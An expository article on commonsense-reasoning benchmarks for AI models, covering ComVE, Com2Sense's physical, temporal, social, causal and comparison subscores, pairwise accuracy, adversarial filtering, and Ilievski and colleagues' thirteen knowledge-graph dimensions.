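# Testing commonsense by type: what separate physical, temporal, social, causal and comparison scores show about AI models

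## What a commonsense violation is, and why tests sort violations by type

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "common sense" to mean the everyday knowledge that nearly every adult has and expects others to have, and the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it. This knowledge includes the facts that cups fall when nothing holds them up and that people resent insults. Researchers test AI models for common sense by giving them sentences, questions or pictures and comparing the models' answers with the ones people find obvious. Many of these tests produce one overall score. A few also produce separate scores for physical, temporal, social, causal and comparison reasoning.

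Research on common sense is nearly as old as AI. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. McCarthy defines a program as having common sense if, without being asked, it draws "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it already knows and what people tell it. He doesn't specify how wide that class must be.

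McCarthy's example was a person who sits at a desk at home and has to get to the airport. The program should conclude that the person ought to walk to the car. In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel objected that this does not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper and nobody had mentioned what time it was. He added that McCarthy had not explained how a machine holding millions of facts would find the relevant ones. McCarthy replied that he had left out facts such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" because a county contains so many pairs of places that nobody remembers a sentence for each, and giving them all to the machine would be cheating. Commonsense conclusions hold by default, not with certainty, and people work many of them out on the spot.

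Little common sense is written down, partly because writers have no reason to state what their readers already know. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and whether you could make a salad from a polyester shirt. They call the knowledge needed to answer such questions "largely unverbalized" and add that people cannot observe most of their own reasoning with it. Many other situations are rarely written about because they almost never come up. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but hardly any text mentions the case, so the robot would have to infer the rule from more general knowledge. It is hard to decide how general that knowledge should be. A rule that sharp things leave holes in soft things works for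 carrots but fails for water, where the hole closes at once.

### Spotting a violation and committing one

A commonsense violation is a statement, event or piece of advice that conflicts with what nearly everyone takes for granted about everyday life. A false statement isn't necessarily a violation. If a textbook misdates a minor battle by a year, most readers will see nothing odd. A violation also doesn't have to be impossible. Refrigerating an elephant violates common sense, even though someone with a large enough cold store could do it. A sentence describes a violation if people who hear it without further explanation agree that something is wrong. This standard is less clear in borderline cases, where some people consider a fact common sense and others consider it general knowledge.

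Researchers look for violations either in the test material or in the model's reply. In a detection test, the model has to notice a violation in a sentence or scene. In a default-answer test, the material is ordinary, and any violation is in the model's own reply. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) uses default-answer questions. One asks whether to walk or drive to the agency across the street when returning a rental car. Advising the user to walk is a violation because the car would be left behind.

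A high detection score is rather weak evidence about a model's default answers, because a detection question more or less signals that something may be wrong. The robot waiter gets no such warning. It might answer correctly when asked whether a cockroach belongs in a wine glass, but still pour wine into a glass with a cockroach in it when a guest orders a drink.

### One total: SemEval-2020 Task 4

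SemEval is a recurring competition in which research teams run their systems on the same language problems. Its Task 4 in 2020, ComVE (Commonsense Validation and Explanation), was a detection test. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, paid crowd workers to write pairs of similar sentences, one sensible and one not, such as "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge". For each bad sentence, the worker also wrote one correct reason why it made no sense (an elephant is much bigger than a fridge) and two wrong ones (an elephant cannot eat a fridge). The organisers checked the submissions by hand and accepted about 30%. The final dataset had 11,997 items, of which they kept 1,000 for the final test.

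Teams could enter three subtasks. Some 39 teams submitted systems for the basic one, picking out the bad sentence.

| Subtask | Best system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the sentence that makes no sense | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| Pick the correct reason from three | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Write a reason (human raters, scale 0 to 3) | 2.10 | 2.58 |

The 99.1% comes from people who worked on trial items, not the test set, so the gap of about two points is only approximate. Wang and colleagues thought the language models of the day had absorbed real commonsense knowledge from billions of words of text, but they also listed several ways in which the test was easier than it looked. Choosing the worse of two sentences is easier than judging one sentence alone. Many workers had taken ideas from Open Mind Common Sense, a public collection of everyday statements, and the three best systems had used the same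 collection. Some items followed obvious patterns, with dozens built on "put X into Y". In the training data, words such as "not" and "cannot" appeared about three times as often in correct reasons as in wrong ones, which offered a clue that required no common sense.

ComVE's items varied widely. In one pair, a mother is either happy or upset about her son's high grades. In another, an ambulance takes someone hurt in a car crash to either a hospital or a restaurant for treatment. Each subtask had a single total score, with no breakdown by type. The winning score of 97.0% means 30 wrong answers in 1,000. If, hypothetically, 50 of the items depended on how people feel and all 30 errors were among them, the system would have the same 97.0% total but only 40% on those items, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

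A subscore, computed from only the questions of one type, can reveal a weakness that the total hides and give developers some idea what to fix. Earlier research also gave reason to expect uneven results across types. Davis and Marcus judged in 2015 that formal reasoning about time was "largely solved". For example, a program told that Mozart was born earlier and died younger than Beethoven could infer that Mozart died first. Researchers had made much less progress on physical processes and social interactions. But that judgement concerned hand-built logical systems, and a model that learns from text may well have different weaknesses.

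### Five dimensions, of two different kinds

The division into five types comes from *COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a later test made of true and false sentences. In this section, a dimension is a type of common sense that a test scores separately. The definitions below paraphrase those in *COM2SENSE*, but the examples are new.

| Dimension | What it covers | A violation |
|---|---|---|
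| Physical | Properties of objects, space and motion, and what objects are good for | Maria carried the soup home in a string bag. |
| Temporal | How long things take, how often they happen and in what order | Omar had his head shaved on Monday and wore his hair in a plait on Tuesday. |
| Social | Feelings, intentions, reactions and customs | At the funeral, the guests congratulated the widow. |
| Causal | Whether a cause explains an event, or an event follows from a cause | The pavement got wet, and that made it rain. |
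| Comparison | Which of two or more possibilities is the most plausible | A teaspoon empties a bathtub faster than pulling the plug does. |

The five types fall into two groups. Physical, temporal and social are knowledge domains, which describe what a sentence is about. Causal and comparison are reasoning scenarios, which describe the inference a reader has to make. The groups overlap because every inference is about something. The sentence about rain is both causal and physical, and the bathtub sentence is both a comparison and physical. Rewriting the funeral example as "The guests congratulated the widow to comfort her" makes it both social and causal.

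Singh and colleagues allowed for this overlap by giving every sentence both a domain and a scenario. They also acknowledge that the domains are not always "strictly exclusive", since a choice of transport, for example, involves both vehicles and travel time. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on everyday cause and effect, combines similar categories but starts with causal reasoning, which it divides by subject into physical, social, biological and temporal causality. Its temporal class rests on the principle that a cause must come before its effect, but this is also true of causes in the other classes, so the classes overlap.

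The five subscores therefore overlap. On a test that crosses the two groups, each question counts towards both a domain score (physical, social or temporal) and a scenario score (causal or comparison), so a weakness in one can show up as a weakness in the other. Suppose a model gets 90% of physical and social questions right and 60% of temporal ones, whatever inference they call for. If half the causal questions are about time but only a tenth of the comparison questions are, the model will score 75% on causal reasoning and 87% on comparison. A reader who saw only those two scores would conclude that the model is worse at causal reasoning, although the gap comes entirely from the temporal questions.

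The uneven share of temporal questions in this example is a confound, meaning a second difference between two groups of questions that could explain the gap in their scores. Differences in sentence length, word rarity or the presence of numbers can also be confounds.

### Where the types come from

Singh and colleagues cite the theory of core knowledge, from developmental psychology, as a broad inspiration for their choice of types. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that people start life with a small number of separate mental systems, rather than a single all-purpose learning device or countless specialised ones. Four of these systems represent objects, agents and their actions, number, and space, and there may be a fifth for social partners. In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) describe the same systems as "domain specific", meaning that each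 deals with its own kind of thing.

The systems follow different rules and break down at different points, which is evidence that they are separate. Infants expect an object to hold together, to move along an unbroken path and to affect other objects only by touching them. They don't apply these rules to people, whom they expect to pursue goals efficiently. Infants can track only about three objects at a time. Their sense of number works for much larger sets but is imprecise, and at six months they need one set to be about twice the size of another to tell them apart. Much of this evidence comes from measuring how long babies look at a scene, since they look longer when something changes in an informative way.

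*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), a later statement of the theory, lists six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. They work automatically and unconsciously, which is perhaps another reason people leave common sense unwritten.

Core knowledge theory supports some of the five dimensions but not others. Its systems for objects and places correspond fairly well to the physical dimension, and those for agents and social partners to the social one. Neither the 2007 list nor the 2024 list includes time. Davis and Marcus do name time, along with space, naive physics and naive psychology, as a basic domain of everyday reasoning, but they offer no experiments to show that people handle these domains separately. Core knowledge theory has no separate system for causal or comparison reasoning. Ideas about causes appear within the other systems, as contact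 between objects or as the goals of agents, which fits the view that causal reasoning is a kind of inference that applies across subjects.

Even for the physical and social types, the support is limited. Core knowledge is what infants have before they can speak, while a test sentence about funeral manners draws on what people learn over years of living among others. A separation in the human mind also need not exist in a model that learned from text, so only the model's scores can show whether its physical and social skills are separate.

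### What would make a subscore trustworthy

AI researchers have begun to borrow psychologists' terms for the ways a test score can mislead. One is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The BLEU scoring in ComVE's third subtask clearly lacked it. Besides using human ratings, the organisers scored the written reasons with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a text shares with reference answers. One team found that copying out the nonsensical sentence as the explanation earned a BLEU score of 17.23, enough for fourth place among the submissions, even though the copy explained nothing.

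Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. A subscore has to meet a stricter standard than a total score does. If a model's social score predicts its results on physical tasks as well as it predicts its results on other social tasks, the score probably reflects general ability rather than social commonsense in particular. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a valid test should correlate only with tests of similar things.

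Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability under test was defined as a composite of several parts. The reviewers recommend measuring such parts separately, which supports using subscores. They also warn about skills that a test requires but does not measure, and give common sense as one example. A wrong answer may then come from poor reasoning or from a missing fact. A model that has never learned what a string bag is will fail the soup question for a reason unrelated to physical reasoning. They suggest testing the background knowledge separately first and adjusting the score accordingly.

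Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Subscores need these most because they rest on fewer questions. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of plus or minus about 2.5 points. On 50 questions the margin is about 11 points, so two types can easily differ by ten points by chance.

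## Com2Sense: the test that introduced the five-way split

Singh and colleagues released Com2Sense in June 2021. It contains about 4,000 complementary pairs, each made up of one true sentence and one false sentence that differ in only a few words. The model reads one sentence at a time and labels it true or false, whereas systems in ComVE's basic task saw both sentences together.

Here are two new pairs in the Com2Sense format:

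| Labels | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, comparison, no numbers | A loaded wheelbarrow rolls more easily over pavement than over dry sand. | A loaded wheelbarrow rolls more easily over dry sand than over pavement. |
| Temporal, causal, numbers | The shop closes at 6:00 and is 40 minutes away, so Nadia left at 5:00 to buy paint. | The shop closes at 6:00 and is 40 minutes away, so Nadia left at 5:50 to buy paint. |

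Every sentence in Com2Sense has labels for its domain, its scenario and its numeracy, meaning whether it involves numbers. The three domains and two scenarios make six groups, so a reader can compare causal with comparison sentences within a single domain, without an uneven mix of domains distorting the result.

Singh and colleagues planned the test around these types instead of collecting sentences and sorting them afterwards. Some cases are still borderline, and another labeller might reasonably call Nadia's trip physical. WinoWhat, a later project, measured how well labellers agree on such choices.

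### Writing sentences to fool RoBERTa

Crowd workers wrote the pairs while RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had released in 2019, labelled their sentences. The workers had an incentive to write sentences that RoBERTa labelled incorrectly. Singh and colleagues then discarded the pairs on which it had made no mistakes.

The filter left more room to measure progress than there was in ComVE, where the winning score was 97%. But it also ties the difficulty of each type to one model's strengths and weaknesses.

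Suppose workers draft 100 physical and 100 temporal pairs. RoBERTa solves 60 of the physical pairs and 30 of the temporal ones, and the researchers discard those. A newer model solves everything RoBERTa solves, plus half of the remaining pairs of each type. It would score 80% on physical pairs and 65% on temporal ones on the full set, but it scores 50% on both types on the surviving pairs, so the filtered test hides the 15-point gap.

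The filter can also create a gap between two domains where a model did equally well on the original drafts. Suppose another model solves 80 of the 100 drafts in each domain, again including all those that RoBERTa solved. On the surviving pairs, it gets 20 of 40 physical ones right, or 50%, and 50 of 70 temporal ones, or 71%.

These figures are invented, and the real effect may have been smaller. Workers could also have made it larger, since anyone who noticed that RoBERTa often got a certain kind of sentence wrong had good reason to write more of them. Either way, a Com2Sense subscore measures how well a model handles the physical, social or temporal sentences that RoBERTa tended to get wrong, rather than a fair sample of everyday facts of that type.

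### Pairwise accuracy

Standard accuracy on Com2Sense is the share of single sentences that a model labels correctly. Pairwise accuracy is the share of complementary pairs in which it labels both sentences correctly. A model that calls every sentence true gets 50% standard accuracy and 0% pairwise accuracy. Random guessing gets, on average, 50% standard accuracy and 25% pairwise accuracy.

Scoring by pairs removes many of the clues that made ComVE easier than it looked. If a model has learned that sentences about refrigerators tend to be true, it will call both sentences of a refrigerator pair true and get no credit for the pair. The only clues left are in the words that differ between the two sentences. For instance, if the false sentences often contained "never" where their partners had "usually", a model could identify the false ones without knowing anything about refrigerators.

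If a model's errors on the two sentences of a pair were independent, its pairwise accuracy would equal the square of its standard accuracy. This was nearly true of the best system that Singh and colleagues tested, UnifiedQA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model already trained on many question-answering datasets, which they trained further on Com2Sense. Its standard accuracy was 71.31%, which squares to 50.85%, and its pairwise accuracy was 51.26%. BERT-base, a much smaller model from 2018, had a standard accuracy of 51.79%, which squares to 26.82%. Its pairwise accuracy was only 12.91%, about half that figure and below the 25% expected from random guessing.

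A little algebra shows what BERT-base was doing. Write *a* for standard accuracy and *p* for pairwise accuracy, both as fractions. Let *s* be the share of pairs with exactly one correct label and *r* the share with none. Then *a* = *p* + *s*/2, and the three shares *p*, *s* and *r* add up to 1. It follows that

- *s* = 2(*a* − *p*)
- *r* = 1 − 2*a* + *p*

One sentence in each pair is true and the other false, so a model that gets exactly one right must have given both the same label. For BERT-base, *s* is 2 × (51.79 − 12.91), or about 78%. In those pairs, the words that changed the meaning had no effect on the model's label.

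The table below applies the same calculation to other systems. The underlying scores for RoBERTa-large and T5-large come from a list in *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) that compares the paper's method with earlier results. The rest are from Singh and colleagues.

| | Standard accuracy | Pairwise accuracy | Square of standard accuracy | Same label for both sentences | Both labels wrong |
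|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 51.8% | 12.9% | 26.8% | 77.8% | 9.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.4% | 33.3% | 35.3% | 52.2% | 14.5% |
| T5-large | 60.6% | 41.8% | 36.7% | 37.6% | 20.6% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 36.5% | 18.2% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 40.1% | 8.6% |
| People | 96.5% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The last two columns show different kinds of failure. A model that gives both sentences the same label either failed to detect the difference between them or gave it too little weight to change the label. A model that gets both labels wrong responded to the difference, but in the wrong direction. DeBERTa-large reversed pairs about twice as often as UnifiedQA-3B, while the two were almost equally likely to give both sentences the same label. So most of UnifiedQA-3B's improvement over DeBERTa-large came from reversing fewer pairs.

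RoBERTa-large trails T5-large by 1.2 points in standard accuracy and 8.5 points in pairwise accuracy. Some of this gap may come from how the test was built, since workers wrote it to defeat a RoBERTa model, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

UnifiedQA-3B's close match with the square does not prove that its errors were independent. A model that knew the answers to 42.6% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would have the same standard accuracy. Its pairwise accuracy would be 57.0% if it guessed each sentence by coin toss, and 42.6% if it always gave both sentences of an unfamiliar pair the same label. UnifiedQA-3B's actual 51.3% lies between these, so a mixture of knowledge, coin tosses and repeated labels would explain the result just as well.

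### The same pairs, answered by way of explanations

Jung and colleagues noticed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, often gave the same answer to a statement and its opposite. For example, it accepted both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. The researchers designed a way of questioning it to work around this inconsistency.

Jung and colleagues first ask GPT-3 for one reason why the statement is true and one reason why it is false. GPT-3 then judges whether each reason and its negation are true. If it accepts one and rejects the other, they keep the reason. If it gives both the same label, they ask it for reasons why that reason is true and why it is false, repeating the process up to a set depth. They then remove any branch of reasons that never reaches a statement GPT-3 judges consistently.

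They then give each surviving reason *E* a weight for how strongly the model believes it:

belief in *E* = [P(true | *E*) − P(true | not *E*)] / [P(true | *E*) + P(true | not *E*)]

Here P(true | *E*) is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the answer "true" when given *E*. If it assigns 0.9 to a reason and 0.3 to the negation, the weight is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. If it assigns 0.9 to both, the weight is zero. A standard solver then looks for the combination of true and false labels that best fits all the weighted reasons and the logical links between them, and that combination determines the answer to the original statement.

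On the development set, a portion of Com2Sense for trying out methods, GPT-3 scored 58.1% when it answered directly. Sampling several explanations and taking a majority vote raised this to 61.4%, and the full method raised it to 72.5%. The underlying model was the same each time, so the first score was low partly because of how the answers were obtained. A developer who saw only that score might have concluded that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge to do much better than guess.

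On the test set, the method reached 75.0% standard accuracy and 68.7% pairwise accuracy, beating UnifiedQA-3B by less than four points on single sentences and by more than 17 points on pairs. By the algebra above, GPT-3 gave both sentences the same label in only 12.6% of pairs, but got both wrong in 18.7%. Its answers had become more consistent, and when it made a mistake in a pair, it now usually got both sentences wrong.

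Pairwise accuracy therefore depends on consistency as well as knowledge of the world, and a low pairwise score for one type could come from a lack of either. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) separates the two by supplying the knowledge. It describes 24 small artificial worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a red token or a blue one. Three models with three to four billion parameters each judge descriptions of both outcomes, with and without evidence about which is correct. When a model has the evidence, inconsistent answers can't be due to a missing fact about everyday life. Four of the worlds concern the order of events, so the same design could help show whether a low temporal score comes from not knowing how long things take or from judging opposite statements inconsistently.

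### Which combinations were hard

Singh and colleagues also broke the scores down by domain and scenario together. Causal sentences were harder for the models than comparisons in the physical domain, but comparisons were harder in the social and temporal domains.

The models found causal sentences harder than comparisons only when the subject was physical. A general weakness in causal reasoning should have made causal sentences harder in every domain, so this reversal counts against reading the scenario scores as a sign of one. A total score for "causal reasoning" averages domains with opposite results, and a different mix of domains could make the models look strong at causal reasoning instead of weak.

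The pattern has several possible explanations. Physical comparisons may be easy because people often write about which things are heavier, faster or more fragile, and language models learn from what people write. Social comparisons often depend on small differences in tact. It may be obvious why a guest was offended but less obvious which of two apologies would be better received. The workers may also have found different ways to fool RoBERTa in the different groups, in which case the pattern would come from the sentences they wrote and be weak evidence about kinds of reasoning.

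Chance could also explain the smaller gaps. If the 4,000 pairs were spread evenly across the six groups, each group would have about 670. A pairwise score near 50% on that many pairs has a margin of error of roughly four points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of more than five. The real margins are wider because models are scored on only part of the dataset, and the rest is used for training and development.

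### The share of sentences with numbers

About 59% of the temporal sentences involve numbers, compared with 24% of the physical ones, because people normally describe durations, dates and ages with numbers. A model with poor number skills will therefore get a low temporal score even if it understands time as well as it understands anything else.

Imagine a model that scores 50% on sentences without numbers and 35% on sentences with them, in every domain. It has no particular weakness in temporal reasoning. Its subscores would be:

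- temporal: 0.41 × 50 + 0.59 × 35 = 41.2%
- physical: 0.76 × 50 + 0.24 × 35 = 46.4%

The gap of about five points comes entirely from the numbers. The gap that numbers produce is the difference between the two shares multiplied by the points a model loses when numbers appear, which here is 0.35 × 15, or 5.25 points.

By the same formula, a model would have to do almost 29 points worse on sentences with numbers for numbers alone to create a 10-point gap between its temporal and physical scores. If it does only 15 points worse, numbers explain about half of the gap. They can also hide a real difference. A model that was five points better at time than at physics, but did 15 points worse on sentences with numbers, would get about the same score on both.

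The numeracy labels in Com2Sense make it possible to check whether sentences with numbers explain a gap between temporal and physical scores. One way is to compare the two scores separately on sentences with and without numbers. Another is to reweight the temporal score so that sentences with numbers have the same share as in the physical score. In the example above, that share is 24%, and reweighting raises the temporal score from 41.2% to 46.4%, the same as the physical score.

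One argument against this adjustment is that ordinary reasoning about time often involves arithmetic, such as working out that 5:50 is too late for a shop 40 minutes away. Without the sentences that contain numbers, the temporal score measures a narrower ability, mostly a grasp of sequence and of roughly how long things last. Whether to adjust depends on what the score is for. The unadjusted score is better for judging whether a model can be trusted to plan a day's appointments, since appointments involve numbers. To find out why the score is low, and whether more training on temporal facts would raise it, a reader needs the adjusted one.

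### Training on one scenario and testing on the other

Singh and colleagues went further than most designers of typed tests, because they ran an experiment to find out whether two of their types were really different. They trained DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, on causal sentences only or on comparison sentences only, and tested each version on both. These are the pairwise scores:

| | Tested on causal | Tested on comparison |
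|---|---|---|
| Trained on causal | 35.46% | 28.25% |
| Trained on comparison | 26.43% | 43.86% |

Training DeBERTa on the wrong scenario lowered its score by nine points on causal sentences and almost 16 points on comparisons. Random guessing would score 25%, so DeBERTa did little better than chance on any scenario it hadn't trained on. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that causal and comparison reasoning are distinct.

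The drops are probably too large to be chance. With 1,000 test pairs, for example, scores like these would have margins of error of about three points. The drops could reflect distinct kinds of reasoning, but the two scenarios also differ in wording. Comparison sentences tend to contain "than", "rather" and "more", while causal ones tend to contain "because", "so" and "since". A model trained only on comparisons may learn to check what stands on either side of "than". Since that check is useless in sentences without the word, the model would fail on causal sentences even if the underlying reasoning were much the same.

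An experiment could separate the two explanations by wording causal statements as comparisons, such as "It is more likely that rain made the pavement wet than that the wet pavement made it rain." If the version of DeBERTa trained on comparisons did well on these sentences, the wording would have been the obstacle. If it stayed near 26%, the case for two kinds of reasoning would be much stronger.

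Even a clean result would not show what the model could do before the training, because the experiment measured only what DeBERTa learned from a few thousand sentences at most. A failure to transfer shows that the training was narrow, but the abilities might be separate or the model might have learned only the surface of the task. Similarly, people who cram for a multiple-choice history exam may do no better on an essay exam about the same period, which doesn't mean they have two separate memories for history.

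Singh and colleagues assumed from the outset that physical, social and temporal common sense are distinct, and did not run a transfer test on the domains. Core knowledge theory is about people, so it can't replace such a test on a model trained on text.

A domain test would also need a control, because a model trained on physical sentences and tested on social ones would lose some accuracy simply from the change in vocabulary. To judge that loss, researchers could train another copy on sentences about kitchens, then test it on sentences about building sites, which are also physical, and on sentences about weddings, which are social. If accuracy fell no more on weddings than on building sites, the boundary between physical and social common sense would have no special importance for the model.

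### Newer models on material from Com2Sense

The scores from 2021 and 2022 describe models far weaker than those in ordinary use in late 2026, so neither the totals nor the ranking of the types can be assumed to hold for current systems. The more recent results come from studies that changed the test's sentences for their own purposes.

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) turned Com2Sense material into 3,822 small decision problems based on 216 scenarios. Each problem gives a situation, an extra condition and two possible outcomes, and the model must pick the more likely one. One might ask whether to clean up a spill with a mop or a broom, given that the spill is dry rice. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, got 93.8% right when it wrote out its reasoning several times and took the most common answer. The newer Llama-3.1-70B got 90.8%. Feng and colleagues judged this the easiest of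 the three datasets they used.

These percentages can't be compared with UnifiedQA-3B's 71.3%, because choosing between two stated outcomes is easier than judging a sentence alone. Feng and colleagues also left out the problems that their own method could not answer, so the 93.8% score covers only the remaining problems, which may be easier or harder than the excluded ones. In their method, a model lists factors that bear on a decision, matches the condition to those factors and combines their probabilities. If the condition matches no factor, the result is "unknown". *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these unknowns to lists of factors that are too short, and has the model generate a much fuller list before it decides.

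Another experiment by Feng and colleagues is directly relevant to what a comparison score measures. They took 350 cases in which two different conditions both favoured the same outcome, and asked people which condition favoured it more strongly, or whether there was no difference. Models then estimated a probability for each condition with the other hidden. GPT-4's estimates matched the human ranking with an F1 score of 0.289, below the 0.333 that random guessing gives. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) When GPT-4 was given the two conditions side by side and chose between them, its score rose to 0.540.

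So the same model, on the same material, did clearly better than chance when it saw both options together and worse than chance when it didn't. Comparison sentences in Com2Sense always name both options, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model would rank two options correctly if it saw them separately, as an assistant does when it rates one flat on Monday and another on Thursday.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, used Com2Sense to test how well models estimate probabilities. They started from published trees of explanations, of the kind Jung and colleagues' method produces, and had newer models estimate the probabilities that determine the final true or false answer. The two large models they tested without extra training were GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One scored 77.9% and the other 68.5%. These figures probably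 understate what the models could do, because the explanations were already fixed and estimating probabilities well doesn't help much when the explanations are bad.

The method of reading out an answer mattered a good deal here too. Wang and colleagues read the answers of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, from the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false". It scored 49.4%, no better than chance. After they trained the same model to estimate probabilities, it scored 73.5% on the same trees.

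*BIRD* and *Always Tell Me The Odds* show that open models could handle much of the material in Com2Sense by 2024. Neither paper reports pairwise accuracy or separate scores for the domains and scenarios, so their results don't show whether physical causal sentences are still harder than physical comparisons, as they were for earlier models. The labels for domain, scenario and numeracy are public, so anyone with access to a current model could check this on the development set with little effort.

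The answer might be hard to interpret if current models score as well as people do. People's pairwise accuracy is 95.0%, so they differ from the official answer on about one pair in 20, through carelessness or because the answer is debatable. In a type with 600 pairs, that would be about 30 pairs. If a model scored 97% on that type and 94% on another of the same size, the difference would be 18 pairs, and a few more debatable sentences in one type could account for all of it.

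## Thirteen dimensions from knowledge graphs, and lists drawn from theory

Singh and colleagues picked their five types first, then had people write sentences to fit them. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, instead looked for types in facts that other researchers had already collected. They reviewed 20 sources of everyday knowledge, including dictionaries, labelled photographs and language models. Most were knowledge graphs.

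A knowledge graph is a database in which each fact joins two things by a named relation. "Food", "is located at" and "pantry" together make one fact. Here are some facts about food, with the dimension that Ilievski and colleagues gave each one:

| Fact | Source | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Food is located at a pantry. | ConceptNet, built largely from Open Mind Common Sense | Spatial |
| Food is capable of going rotten. | ConceptNet | Utility |
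| People who watch a movie together want to get some food. | ATOMIC, a crowdsourced graph of what surrounds everyday events | Desire/goal |
| Food has the effect of food allergy. | Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia | Temporal |
| Home cooking is healthier than fast food. | WebChild, a graph extracted automatically from the web | Comparative |

Going rotten seems an odd thing to call a utility, but the team sorted whole relations rather than single facts. ConceptNet uses the relation "capable of" for anything that a thing typically does. The team put that relation under utility, next to "used for", so every "capable of" fact counted as utility.

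ATOMIC has nine relations, ConceptNet has 34, and one collection of labelled photographs has more than 40,000. Sources also use different names for the same relation, such as "type of" and "subclass of". Ilievski and colleagues grouped all these relations by hand into 13 dimensions. Besides the five in the table, these are lexical (word forms), similarity, distinctness (opposites and other contrasts), taxonomic (what kind of thing something is), part-whole, creation, quality, and relational-other, a remainder that holds vague links such as the one between food and refrigerators.

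### Where the five types end up

Only two of Com2Sense's five types, time and comparison, stay mostly intact in the thirteen dimensions, and the temporal dimension is broader than Com2Sense's temporal type. Ilievski and colleagues include causal relations in it because causes and prerequisites put events in order. But many events come in a fixed order without one causing the next, as Monday and Tuesday do. A model that was good at sequences but bad at causes would get a single middling temporal score that hid the difference.

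Comparison is one of the thirteen dimensions, but only WebChild contains explicit comparisons. The merged graph used in the team's experiments does not include WebChild, so none of the experiments covers comparison.

The list has no social dimension. ATOMIC is mostly about people, and its nine relations fall under three dimensions. The three about wants and intentions go under desire/goal, and the one about personal traits goes under quality. The other five, including the two for how people feel after an event, go under temporal. So the fact that someone feels hurt after an insult counts as temporal, just like the fact that cooking comes before eating. Physical knowledge is also split up, mainly across the spatial, part-whole, quality and utility dimensions.

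This happens because a relation describes how two things are connected, whatever those things are. "Capable of" can link a knife to cutting or a friend to forgiving. The dimensions are closer to Com2Sense's reasoning scenarios than to its knowledge domains, but they match neither.

They also depend heavily on what the builders of each source cared about. The merged graph has only about 500 creation facts, while ATOMIC alone has 346,000 temporal ones. By the team's counts, about 58% of the facts in ConceptNet, the best-known source, fall into relational-other, which has no real definition.

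### Do language models group the facts the same way?

Ilievski and colleagues tested the list in two ways. First, they compared it with groupings made using language models. They turned each fact into a sentence and used BERT and RoBERTa to convert it into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences that a model processes in similar ways get similar numbers. A standard clustering program then divided the embeddings into 13 groups, without any information about the 13 dimensions on the list.

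The team measured the match with the adjusted Rand index. This is the number of pairs of facts that both groupings place in the same group, minus the number expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose two people each sort the same ten facts into two piles of five, and swapping one fact between the first person's piles would make them match the second person's. Each person puts 20 pairs of facts together, and 12 of those pairs are the same for both people. There are 45 possible pairs, so the number expected to match by chance is 20 × 20 / 45, or about 8.9. The index is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9), or 0.28, even though the two people agree about eight of the ten facts.

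BERT's groups scored 0.226 for agreement with the dimensions, and RoBERTa's scored 0.235. Both scores are weak but clearly better than chance. Ilievski and colleagues expected weak agreement because a fact's dimension depends only on its relation, while an embedding also reflects the two things the relation joins. RoBERTa's groups were based partly on subject, with one mainly about positive emotions and another full of terms from natural science.

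Distinctness was the exception. In a sample of 5,000 facts, one RoBERTa group had 390 members, 360 of them distinctness facts. This may reflect the wording of the sentences more than RoBERTa's grasp of opposites. The team wrote the sentences from templates, one for each relation, so those about opposites had much the same wording.

The low index gives little reason to think that a language model keeps its knowledge in 13 separate parts, each of which could be present or missing independently of the others. The 13 dimensions aren't wrong for that reason, and they can still be a useful way to classify knowledge.

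### Training on one dimension at a time

The second experiment is closer to how developers use subscores. Ilievski and colleagues turned the facts in each dimension into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and two wrong ones. They further trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each dimension, then tested every copy on two existing tests without training it on either. CommonsenseQA covers broad everyday knowledge and has five options per question. SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions and has three options per question.

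| Extra training | Number of training questions | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.0% | 47.3% |
| Creation | 304 | 49.9% | 47.8% |
| Lexical | 107,861 | 49.9% | 49.0% |
| Taxonomic | 340,609 | 62.6% | 52.2% |
| Utility | 63,862 | 67.4% | 54.8% |
| Quality | 116,593 | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| Desire/goal | 194,906 | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Temporal | 312,628 | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| All dimensions | 1,675,874 | 66.2% | 61.0% |

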